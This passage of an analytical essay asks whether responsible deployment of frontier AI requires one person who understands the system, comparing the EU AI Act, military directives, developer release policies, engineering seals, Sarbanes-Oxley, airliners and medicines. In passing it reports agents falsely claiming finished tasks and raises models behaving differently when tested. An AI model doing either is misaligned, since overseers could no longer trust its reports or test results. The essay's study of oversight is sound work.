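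The original proposal was more demanding. It required overseers to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, in wording reproduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021). Even for this stricter requirement, the paper's first suggestion was that engineers be able to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do. The change from "fully" to "properly", with the addition of "relevant", matters a great deal for frontier models. Testers can establish only a minimum for what such a model can do, so nobody can fully understand its capacities, but somebody may properly understand the ones that matter for sorting job applications.

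A second duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

Both articles refer to overseers in the plural, and neither requires any one of them to know everything. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The second check guards against one person's mistake, which a rule requiring only one well-informed person would not do.

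The EU AI Act calls for the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand it. If nobody does, Article 99 allows fines against the provider or deployer, usually an organisation, rather than the overseer. These fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider would break the law by selling a high-risk system that nobody could properly oversee, even if the system never harmed anyone.

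Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendment moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. Article 14 also doesn't apply to a frontier model on its own, because a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. It applies once somebody builds the model into a high-risk system, so it doesn't cover the general release, which people understand least.

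The duty is also easy to meet on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. Baum and colleagues distinguish a role that someone actually carries out from one that an organisation has only assigned. It is harder to say how an inspector would tell the two apart, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the problem of setting standards for "effective" oversight. One modest test would be to give the overseer 50 past cases, ten of which the system got wrong, and count how many of the ten she finds. That would measure whether she knows the system's limitations, which an organisational chart doesn't show.

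### The commander under Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department published its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 text may therefore be replaced soon.

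The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and under the law of war, a requirement the update kept, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand the functioning, capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

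"Functioning" more plausibly refers to how the weapon behaves than to its mechanism, since the duty concerns training for realistic conditions. A driver knows in a similar way how anti-lock brakes feel on ice. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons that use AI, go a little further and call for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how developers built it. But the principles don't specify how much understanding is appropriate or call for one person to have all of it.

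Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the services field them. The officials rely on tests and reviews, and the directive doesn't ask them to master the weapon themselves. The directive tries to join the two roles in the commander. She must take care and obey the law of war, and her service must teach her what the weapon can't do. This training directly addresses the case that troubled Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Without it, the directive works mainly through the reviewers, who can refuse to approve the weapon.

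NSPM-11 puts more emphasis on accountability. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that commanders at every level remain personally accountable under it. The memorandum also requires controllability, which CSIS explains as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. A commander can do this without understanding how the system works, but she needs somebody to tell her when the outcomes look wrong. CSIS describes a typical drone strike in Ukraine as the work of three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the payload and the commander who decides whether to strike. As software takes over the crew's jobs, the commander will still be accountable but will have fewer people to ask.

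Pentagon practice gives some reason to doubt that commanders will get the knowledge they need. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. Without monitoring, a commander can hardly learn how a system is behaving. The unit that helps to teach the department's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo, not from the directive.

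Much also depends on what "appropriate" and "human judgment" mean. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that the popular phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes setting the speed, but is only watching it if the process is keeping the distance to the car ahead. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard and thinks it already applies that standard in a disjointed form. Congress may not supply the missing detail. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports on a bill that would write human judgment into law without explaining what that judgment would look like.

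### Who approves a release at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer was responsible for carrying out the policy and for approving decisions to train or deploy a model, based on tests of its abilities and safeguards. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of the company, took the post that year. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports, and someone must still judge whether those reports are good enough.

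OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and the board can reverse that decision. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set out to rewrite its safety rules.

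Neither document made understanding the model a qualification for the decision-maker. Kaplan knows far more about language models than most executives, but a successor with no scientific training would have had the same authority. The policies instead call for a written record of what the testers found, which the decision-maker must weigh. That record mostly covers what the model can do at its best (question 3) and how well the safeguards would hold.

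Company policies do allow for missing understanding. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied its stricter safeguards without having shown that the model could. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. This is sensible, and it shows that a person can make a defensible decision about a question nobody can answer. But it works only for dangers that the testers thought to ask about, and the company burdened by the precaution also decides when it applies.

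### The state laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 regulate frontier developers directly. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Those duties belong to the company, which can perform all of them without any individual certifying that they understand the model.

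SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while letting government bodies verify what they claim. If no one in the company can answer one of the six questions, the company can say so in its framework.

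In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance. The officer would have had to describe how she had checked compliance and which materials she had reviewed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even this bill would have had her vouch only for the company's compliance and its assessment of the risks, not for her own understanding of the model.

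The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which six technology companies signed with President Trump, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures apply to companies, and none requires a named person to certify that they understand an AI system. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### The engineer's seal and the executive's signature

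Engineering has had longer than AI development to work out what a signature should mean. In the United States, a licensed engineer must be in "responsible charge" of the design of a building or bridge, which means she directly controls and personally supervises the engineering work. She seals the drawings, and a state board can take away her licence if the work is careless. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids her to sign plans on subjects in which she lacks competence, or plans prepared without her direction and control.

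This comes closest to the strict reading of the requirement that one person understand the system, and it does ask for understanding of mechanism. The engineer must know how the load passes from the floor through the beams and columns to the ground. But she doesn't need to know how the crystals in the steel resist the load, because she can rely on the tested strength of each grade. The society's code also allows one engineer to seal the documents for a whole project if qualified engineers have sealed the technical parts they prepared. Here the profession accepts that understanding can be spread among several engineers, provided that one person coordinates the parts.

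Coordination failed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two suspended walkways collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. In the original drawings, both walkways hung from the ceiling on the same rods. During construction, the steel fabricator changed this so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Nobody calculated whether the connections could bear it. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, the engineer who had sealed the drawings, and of his project engineer. Gillum hadn't understood the connection, but his seal made him responsible for making sure someone did.

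Any competent engineer could have done the Hyatt calculation in an afternoon, but nobody can do the equivalent for most outputs of a frontier model. Under a rule as strict as the one for engineers, nobody could seal the model. American law also does not require a seal on every dangerous product. Most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the people who design cars usually need no licence.

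Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement and presents the company's finances fairly.

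The law doesn't require an executive to check every invoice in a large company, but it doesn't let her rely on whatever she happens to know. She must also certify that she is responsible for the company's internal controls, that they are designed to bring important information to her, that she has recently evaluated them, and that she has told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate under a companion section faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if she does so wilfully.

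Because the requirement covers only what the officer knows, she can defend herself by saying she didn't know. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs admitted to a huge fraud and testified that Scrushy knew of it. He denied this, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge in a civil suit ordered him to pay shareholders almost $2.9 billion. The two results are consistent because a civil court needs less proof, but they show how hard it is to convict someone on the basis of what they knew.

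| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Who is answerable | If nobody understands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers | Relevant capacities and limitations | Provider and deployer | Both may face fines once the duties apply |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions | Commanders and operators | Reviewers can refuse approval |
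| Anthropic's policy (2024 version) | Nobody by rule | Test reports, as the basis for a decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stricter safeguards if a listed danger can't be ruled out |
| OpenAI's framework (2025 version) | Nobody by rule | Test reports, as the basis for a decision | Chief executive or his delegate | Stricter safeguards as a precaution |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Nobody, under the core duties | Nothing specified for an individual | The developer | The core duties still apply |
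| White House Accord | Nobody, under its main terms | Nothing specified for an individual | The companies, voluntarily | No legal consequence |
| Licensed engineer | The engineer who seals the design | How the design works, including its mechanism | The same engineer | She may not seal it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The report and the controls behind it | The same officers | They must disclose serious weaknesses to the auditors |

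### What a name is worth without knowledge of the mechanism

Of these rules, only the rule for engineers clearly requires the named person to understand a mechanism, and it applies to structures whose mechanism people know how to calculate. Legislators and officials dealing with AI have asked for knowledge of capabilities and limitations, or for no particular knowledge. This is some evidence about what responsibility requires in practice, but not decisive evidence. Lawmakers may have asked for less because developers lobbied them, or because they knew that requiring people to understand the mechanism would stop the whole industry.

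Naming one person can still be useful. The five members of the release committee each pointed out that the release would have gone ahead without her vote. If the company names one of them as the person who decides, she can't say this. She also has a strong reason to gather what her colleagues already know, for example by asking the engineer which tests are missing, because she will have to explain the gap later.

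Requiring a named person to sign off on a release works only if that person can refuse it, has a right to the information, and faces a penalty for signing carelessly. Without the information, the person is signing a summary that someone else has tidied up. The two companies' policies gave their decision-makers the power to refuse and the reports, but no outside body could punish them for a careless approval the way a licensing board can punish an engineer.

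The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate seems the better template for a frontier developer, because it was written for a person who can't know everything. A similar certificate for an AI model might have the chief executive state that she has read the full test results, that staff who find unexplained behaviour have a way to reach her, and that she has listed every safety-relevant question nobody in the company can answer. She could sign this truthfully without understanding how the model works internally. If she knowingly left a question off the list, the certificate would be false, and a prosecutor could prove it with an email that had told her about the question.

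Such a certificate would force someone to gather the understanding spread across the company. Where nobody at the company has that understanding, the certificate would only record the gap above the signer's name before the release. A law that requires only a signature leaves the signer to decide whether to release the model anyway.

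## The argument that the requirement must be false

Almost none of the rules that now apply to AI developers require one person to understand a whole model. A critic of the single-understander requirement can go further and argue that the requirement is false because it implies that some acceptable deployments are irresponsible. This argument is a reductio, which rejects a premise because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. It has three steps.

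1. The single-understander requirement forbids every deployment of a frontier model.
2. Some deployments of frontier models are responsible.
3. So the requirement is false.

These steps treat the requirement as a condition on permission. The conclusion follows, because a rule that forbids every deployment can't be right if even one deployment is responsible. The critic could make a weaker claim than step 1, since a single responsible deployment that the requirement forbids would be enough.

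### What the requirement forbids

Whether the requirement forbids every frontier deployment depends on what the person must understand. If she must know how the model produces its outputs, the requirement forbids them all, because researchers cannot yet trace how most outputs arise. If she must know what the model can do and cause in every use people make of it, the requirement at least forbids general release. But if she must know only what the model can do and cause in one particular use, step 1 is false. The insurance manager whose model only sorts letters into six trays can answer every question that matters for that use.

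The letter sorter is a very clear case of responsible deployment, so it is a good counterexample to a requirement that one person understand a system's mechanism, since that requirement would forbid it. It doesn't count against the milder requirement that one person understand the system's effects in one use, because that requirement allows it. To refute the milder version, the critic needs a responsible deployment whose effects no one person understands. General release is the obvious candidate, but people disagree about whether it is responsible.

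### Whether step 2 assumes what is in dispute

A defender of the requirement will say that step 2 begs the question. She thinks deployment is irresponsible unless one person understands the system, so telling her that some frontier deployments are responsible gives her no reason to change her mind. She can also reverse the argument, starting from the requirement and concluding that no frontier deployment is responsible. Logic alone can't settle whether to start from the requirement or from the claim that some frontier deployments are responsible.

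The critic may point out that vast numbers of people use these models to draft letters and fix spreadsheets, and few of them feel they are taking part in something wrong. That is some evidence against the requirement, because people are often surer about particular cases than about general principles. But people have been wrong about familiar practices before. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops let customers look at the bones of their feet in an X-ray machine to check the fit. A shopkeeper could have argued in the same way that a rule against careless use of radiation must be false, because it would condemn so many shoe shops.

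The critic's argument is stronger when it uses cases that the defender already accepts. If the requirement is a principle about dangerous technology in general, it should apply to aircraft and medicines too, and a defender who uses them has to explain why she doesn't apply it to them. If she replies that the requirement applies only to AI, she needs a reason for treating AI differently. The dispute is then about whether the differences matter, and neither side can assume the answer.

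### Airliners

No one person understands a whole airliner. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and an engineer who knows everything about the alloy in the turbine blades may know almost nothing about the software that controls cabin pressure. Yet airliners are very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities, gives a worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. At that time, US airlines had recorded one passenger fatality in more than ten years. Requiring one person to understand the whole machine would rule out one of the safest ways to travel, so the requirement can't hold for dangerous machines in general.

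However, somebody understands each part of an airliner. A designer chose the part for a purpose, calculated the loads on it and can say how it is likely to fail. Thousands of people together understand how an airliner works, whereas people mostly don't understand how a frontier model works. So airliners are good evidence that responsible deployment doesn't need one person who understands everything, but not that it can do without people who understand the parts.

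### Medicines

Medicines are a better comparison here, because doctors prescribe some that work for reasons nobody knows. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) uses them to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Designers of earlier medical programs wanted each recommendation to rest on a causal model of the illness and on principles of treatment. London replies that medicine itself often lacks such a model. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. He thinks that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, a carefully checked result can matter more than an explanation.

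Such drugs are a minority, but not a tiny one. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* lists the mechanism as unclear for 49 (8.4 percent) of the 583 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2013 to 2023. "Unclear" may cover drugs whose mechanism scientists partly know, so the share whose mechanism is completely unknown is probably smaller.

According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, American rules don't require a company to know how its drug works if it can show that the drug is safe and has some effect. The diabetes drug metformin entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and how it works is still unclear. But if scientists understand a drug's mechanism well, the company may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of testing. Regulators therefore treat understanding and testing as partial substitutes.

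Thalidomide illustrates what regulators need to know about a drug when its mechanism is unknown. A German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. In 1998 the FDA approved the same drug for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules on pregnancy tests and contraception. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010, so the mechanism was unknown both times. But by 1998 doctors knew what the drug could do to an embryo and controlled who took it.

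Testing can replace an explanation only under certain conditions. Suppose a company gives a drug to n patients and none of them suffers a particular harm. If each patient had a risk p of that harm, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients without a single case therefore suggests that the harm affects fewer than one patient in a thousand. But this holds only if the drug sold is the same as the drug tested and later patients resemble those in the trial.

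Trial results for a medicine usually carry over to ordinary use for two reasons. A medicine is a fixed substance, and lithium doesn't work differently because somebody is studying it. Regulators also approve it for stated uses, so they know roughly who will take it and why. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but a trained person still makes that decision. A frontier model can fail on both counts. If it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, 3,000 clean test runs are weak evidence about the next 3,000 users. And when a model is released for general use, nobody has stated the uses, so testers can't draw a fair sample of them.

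The medicine parallel therefore supports deploying a model with an unknown mechanism on tasks like those people have tested it on, but gives little support to releasing it for everything at once. London takes much the same view of medical AI and would limit such systems to specific tasks on which somebody has confirmed their accuracy.

### Papers with hundreds of authors

Scientists also publish results that none of them could vouch for alone. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors that measured how long certain short-lived particles last. He pointed out that none of them could have done the experiment alone, and that many wouldn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something based on evidence that only other people have, or the group knows it and no individual does. Teams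 have grown since then, and a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, another subatomic particle, had 5,154 authors.

Nobody thinks the physicists should have withheld their result until one of them understood all of it. But publishing a measurement is a low-risk kind of deployment. Two teams with separate detectors had looked for the Higgs boson, so each could check the other's result, and a small error in the measured mass would have hurt nobody.

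Some philosophers who study such teams don't find them a reassuring precedent. Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla argued in 2014 that very large collaborations face a crisis of accountability, because specialists at every stage make choices that involve value judgments, such as how much evidence is enough, and nobody may be able to see the combined effect. The three propose that a collaboration have an explicit account of its members, including their interests and how these might affect the result.

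Many medical journals use a simpler remedy, which is to ask every author to be accountable for making sure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated. An author can honestly promise this about a statistical analysis she couldn't have done herself. She is then accountable for the whole paper, even though she understands only some of it.

The parallels don't show that a frontier model may lack everything that airliners, medicines and papers lack separately. Airliners have no one person who understands the whole aircraft, some medicines have no known mechanism, and some papers have nobody who can vouch for the whole. A bicycle is rideable with either brake missing, but nobody should ride one with both missing. In each parallel, something makes up for what is missing, whether an expert on every part, a trial of a stable substance or a second team with its own detector.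 On general release, a frontier model has at best a weaker version of each.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Understanding spread across many people can also fail if nobody puts it together. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which changed how the plane handled in some conditions. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

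*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that Boeing had found the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Teal confirmed all this to the committee's staff.

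Other people at Boeing did know. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor would leave the plane vulnerable, and after a test flight the following June the same engineer raised the problem of repeated activation. Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the ten-second finding, but Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sending any of them to the FAA. Teal was responsible for the design, yet no engineer reported directly to him.

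The regulator did not put the pieces together either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the review team wrote that information about MCAS went to disconnected groups, which made it "difficult to recognise the impacts and implications of this system".

Defenders of the requirement can fairly cite this case. Boeing's engineers and chief project engineer were in much the same position as the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapons case, and Teal might well have refused his approval if he had known what his colleagues knew. But the three facts he lacked were all about what the system could do and what might happen as a result, and he could have grasped them in a five-minute conversation. The case is therefore a strong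 argument for telling the person who approves a system about its dangers, but not for requiring him to understand its code.

It is less clear that one person needed to have all the knowledge. The review team wanted the FAA to encourage manufacturers to set up a safety function independent of the designers, with the authority to assess the aircraft impartially and influence its design. Such a group could have combined the three facts even if Teal never heard of them. But groups also make mistakes. Boeing's technical experts and pilots discussed repeated activation and decided that crews would manage it with familiar techniques. The review team found that nobody had adequately checked the assumptions behind the design, so some of the understanding was missing altogether, and the rest was spread among different people.

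Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors and to activate only once for each event, and it supported the remedy with analysis of the whole aircraft. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing wrote a document explaining how its studies of hazards to the airplane and to each system fit together, and how a separate analysis of component failures verified the result. It also submitted an integrated safety assessment dated August 2020, and the board accepted both. The process required a written account of how the parts worked together and a check by someone outside the company, but it did not require any one person to understand the whole aircraft.

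### "Ought implies can"

A shorter argument against the requirement uses a principle most moral philosophers accept, "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. The critic says that nobody is able to understand a frontier model in full, and concludes that nobody can have a duty to.

This fails because the requirement gives nobody a duty to understand anything. It tells people not to deploy a system unless somebody understands it, and anyone can obey by not deploying. A rule that nobody may work as a lifeguard unless she can swim demands nothing impossible of people who can't swim. In symbols, with O for "it ought to be that", D for deploying and U for somebody's understanding, the requirement is

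O(D → U), or equivalently O(¬D ∨ U).

Even if no one person can understand an AI system, it is always possible to meet the requirement by not deploying the system. The requirement is therefore consistent with the principle that ought implies can. The critic argues as if the requirement were an obligation to understand the system.

The defender's reply is weaker when withholding a system also does serious harm. Suppose a storm has destroyed most of the gauges on a river. With the remaining gauges, the flood agency would probably warn the towns downstream in time for four floods out of ten. It also has a forecasting model that warned in time for eight of the last ten floods, though nobody understands when it fails. The agency has a duty to warn the towns as well as it can, which means using the model, but the requirement forbids that. If ought implies can, either the duty or the requirement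 must give way, although the principle doesn't determine which. The agency has to compare the likely harms, and here using the model would clearly be likely to do less harm.

So the requirement can't prohibit deployment regardless of the consequences. It could still be a strong reason against deployment that other reasons sometimes outweigh. The flood agency's case is narrow because the agency has a duty to prevent the harm, has nothing better to use, and didn't create the emergency. By contrast, a hospital that bought a diagnostic model nobody understood and then dismissed its radiologists did create its own dependence on the model. It may have to keep the model running until it can hire new radiologists, because switching it off immediately would harm patients, but that doesn't make the purchase responsible.

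Most frontier releases are unlike the flood, because when a developer holds back a new general-purpose model for three months, its customers can usually go on using the previous one and lose only the improvement. The developer may answer that the new model would help scientists find treatments sooner, and that people will die during the delay. This could be true and deserves weight, but the effect is hard to estimate, and a developer with a product to sell isn't the best judge of it. It is also a better reason for giving the model to medical researchers than for giving it to everyone.

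### Sharing out accountability

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for one person who understands an AI system. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that no single company controls a typical AI product. Their example is a system that scans public communications for security threats, built and run by a model provider, a platform company, an integrator and a government agency. Its use gradually expands from specific threats to monitoring the population. Analysts find that certain prompts make the model infer people's political affiliations, and some users learn to get round its safeguards. The platform company might notice the change in use, and the model provider may already have documented the problem with inferences, but neither would know everything that had gone wrong.

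They would therefore make each company responsible for its own contribution, through contracts, outside audits and certificates that the next company in the chain can rely on. They would monitor results continuously after release, because people can't predict many of the harms during development, and they would hold users accountable for misuse. They also doubt that one person could understand the whole system. They call explaining an entire language model "a very difficult, if not impossible task", and they compare a person hunting for errors in fluent AI output to someone looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph.

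This is a sensible way to handle dispersed understanding and should make it easier to find out who knows what. But even if someone is accountable for each part, there may be no one accountable for the whole. Boeing's specialists each dealt with their own part of MCAS, and the paperwork still left out the combination that mattered. Percy and d'Avila Garcez partly address this worry by proposing a monitoring function that would gather signals from every company in the chain, though they admit it would be challenging to build.

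Monitoring is a weaker answer to a lack of understanding because it often means learning from harm after it happens. That is acceptable when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, but much less so when the first failure could be a disaster. Percy and d'Avila Garcez accept that risks to national security, fundamental rights and whole systems may need formal regulation. They also warn that without credible tests, shared information and well-aligned incentives, their mechanisms could become empty performance or fall under the control of the dominant companies.

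### Permitting opaque systems

Nathan Wood defends opaque systems even in war, and part of his defence is also a reductio. Human Rights Watch and other campaigners have demanded human control over each attack. Wood calls demands of this kind a "ban in disguise", because they would rule out any weapon that operates without human supervision once launched. They would also rule out anti-missile defences, which often have to react without waiting for a person and which few people object to. This reductio is stronger than the one about frontier models, because Wood's opponents are much more likely to accept anti-missile defences.

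He argues that a commander can control a weapon by deciding in advance where, when and against what it will operate. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A careful commander could keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be on their machines, or have it attack only when several kinds of sensor agree. She doesn't need to watch it afterwards or understand all of its software. Soldiers who throw grenades can't predict where each fragment will go either, and nobody concludes that they lack control over their grenades.

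Wood still requires the user to be competent, which means knowing the system well enough to "reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about" and to set limits that narrow them. His argument excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. In effect, he requires the user to understand the system's effects but not its mechanism. The developer of a general-purpose model is in a worse position than Wood's commander, because the developer can't keep the model out of every situation in which it fails.

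Wood also distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand it over. The anti-tank weapon extends the commander's will, because she has made the decisions before it is launched. Software that recommends targets can be more worrying, even if a person approves every strike, because people tend to defer to the recommendation and stop deciding for themselves. A chatbot that advises people who can't check its advice looks closer to the second kind. By Wood's standard, leaving the final decision to a person might not be enough to justify a general release.

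### Which version of the requirement falls

The reductio shows that responsible deployment doesn't require one person to understand how a model produces its outputs. That requirement would rule out responsible uses such as the letter sorter and, if it applied to medicine, prescribing lithium.

Aviation also casts some doubt on the demand that one person hold all the relevant knowledge of a system's effects. It seems to manage with teams, and nobody has shown that a team that really combines its knowledge is less safe than one well-informed person. This conclusion is less certain, because a chief engineer with a good safety assessment might count as being "in the position to understand" the aircraft's effects. If so, airliners satisfy the demand and are not a counterexample.

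A weaker requirement withstands this argument: for each question that matters to the intended use, someone must be able to answer it, someone must have combined the answers, and that person must be able to stop the deployment. Airliners meet this requirement when the certification system works, but the 737 MAX did not. Approved medicines meet it for their stated uses, since good enough trials usually make it unnecessary to know how a drug works.

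This argument does not justify releasing a model when nobody can answer the questions about its effects. A country could drop a rule that drivers must know how an engine works and still ban driving blindfolded. To justify such a release, the critic would need an example of a responsible deployment in which people did not know what the system might do, the stakes were high, and withholding it would have done little harm. Airliners, medicines and physics papers do not meet all three conditions.

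The closest parallel to releasing a poorly understood AI model is the first trial of a new drug in people, when doctors don't know what will happen. They give it to a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, start with a small dose, watch them closely and stop if something goes wrong. That ignorance is acceptable because the trial is how doctors find out, and because few people are exposed in the meantime. A developer could run a limited trial of a model on similar terms, but a general release on the first day would expose everyone, including people who never agreed to take part.

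## The argument that frontier AI should be restricted

The reductio starts from harmless deployments, such as a model that only sorts letters, but a defender of requiring one person to understand the system can argue from a dangerous one. Few people would call it responsible to connect a model that nobody understands to a hospital's drug pumps, and the lack of anyone who understands it is one possible reason why.

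1. It is responsible to deploy an AI system only if at least one and the same person understands it well enough to answer for it.
2. Nobody understands a frontier model that well.
3. So it is not responsible to deploy a frontier model now.
4. So developers must wait until somebody understands the model, or limit it to uses that somebody understands already.

Step 1 can't plausibly require understanding a system's mechanism, since people responsibly use medicines whose workings nobody can explain. If it requires understanding the system's effects, step 2 is true of a general release but false of the letter sorter. Step 3 should then say only that a general release is irresponsible. That is still a substantial conclusion, and step 4 lets the developer comply by learning more about the model or letting it do less.

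### Keeping the standard and deferring the deployment

In September 2026 Baum and colleagues gave the clearest recent version of this inference, though their subject is oversight of AI agents. They list three requirements for the technology an overseer uses to set an agent's limits in advance. It must let her state her reasons with their exceptions, not only as a list of fixed rules. It must leave a record that she can compare with those reasons. When she changes her mind, the change must reach the agent before its next round of work. An agent that produced a million machine-readable justifications would fail the second requirement, because no human could read them.

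Baum and colleagues then ask what follows if current systems can't meet these demands. Provided that high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, they argue, the answer is for companies to defer such deployments, "not to weaken the framework". Their reason is that the standard describes what good oversight takes, while whether today's technology can meet it is a question of fact, so finding that it can't doesn't change the standard.

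They leave open whether any present system meets the demands, but the evidence they cite is discouraging. In a live test of agents, Shapira and colleagues found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer system showed they hadn't. An overseer who relied on those reports would wrongly believe the task was done.

This standard differs from the requirement that one person understand everything about an AI system. Baum and colleagues describe a single overseer, but she needn't know everything that anyone knows about the agent. Their paper therefore supports delaying deployment when a standard is unmet, but it doesn't support the single-person requirement.

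This argument also depends on a sound standard. The reductio would refute a standard that ruled out even the letter sorter. It is weaker against one that rules out an agent able to move a company's money, because most people are probably surer that somebody must be able to check the agent than that the company needs it this year.

### Weizenbaum, Parnas and Schwarz

People worried about machines they couldn't understand long before frontier AI existed. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who set machines to work on human affairs might neither understand the machines' logic nor control their actions.

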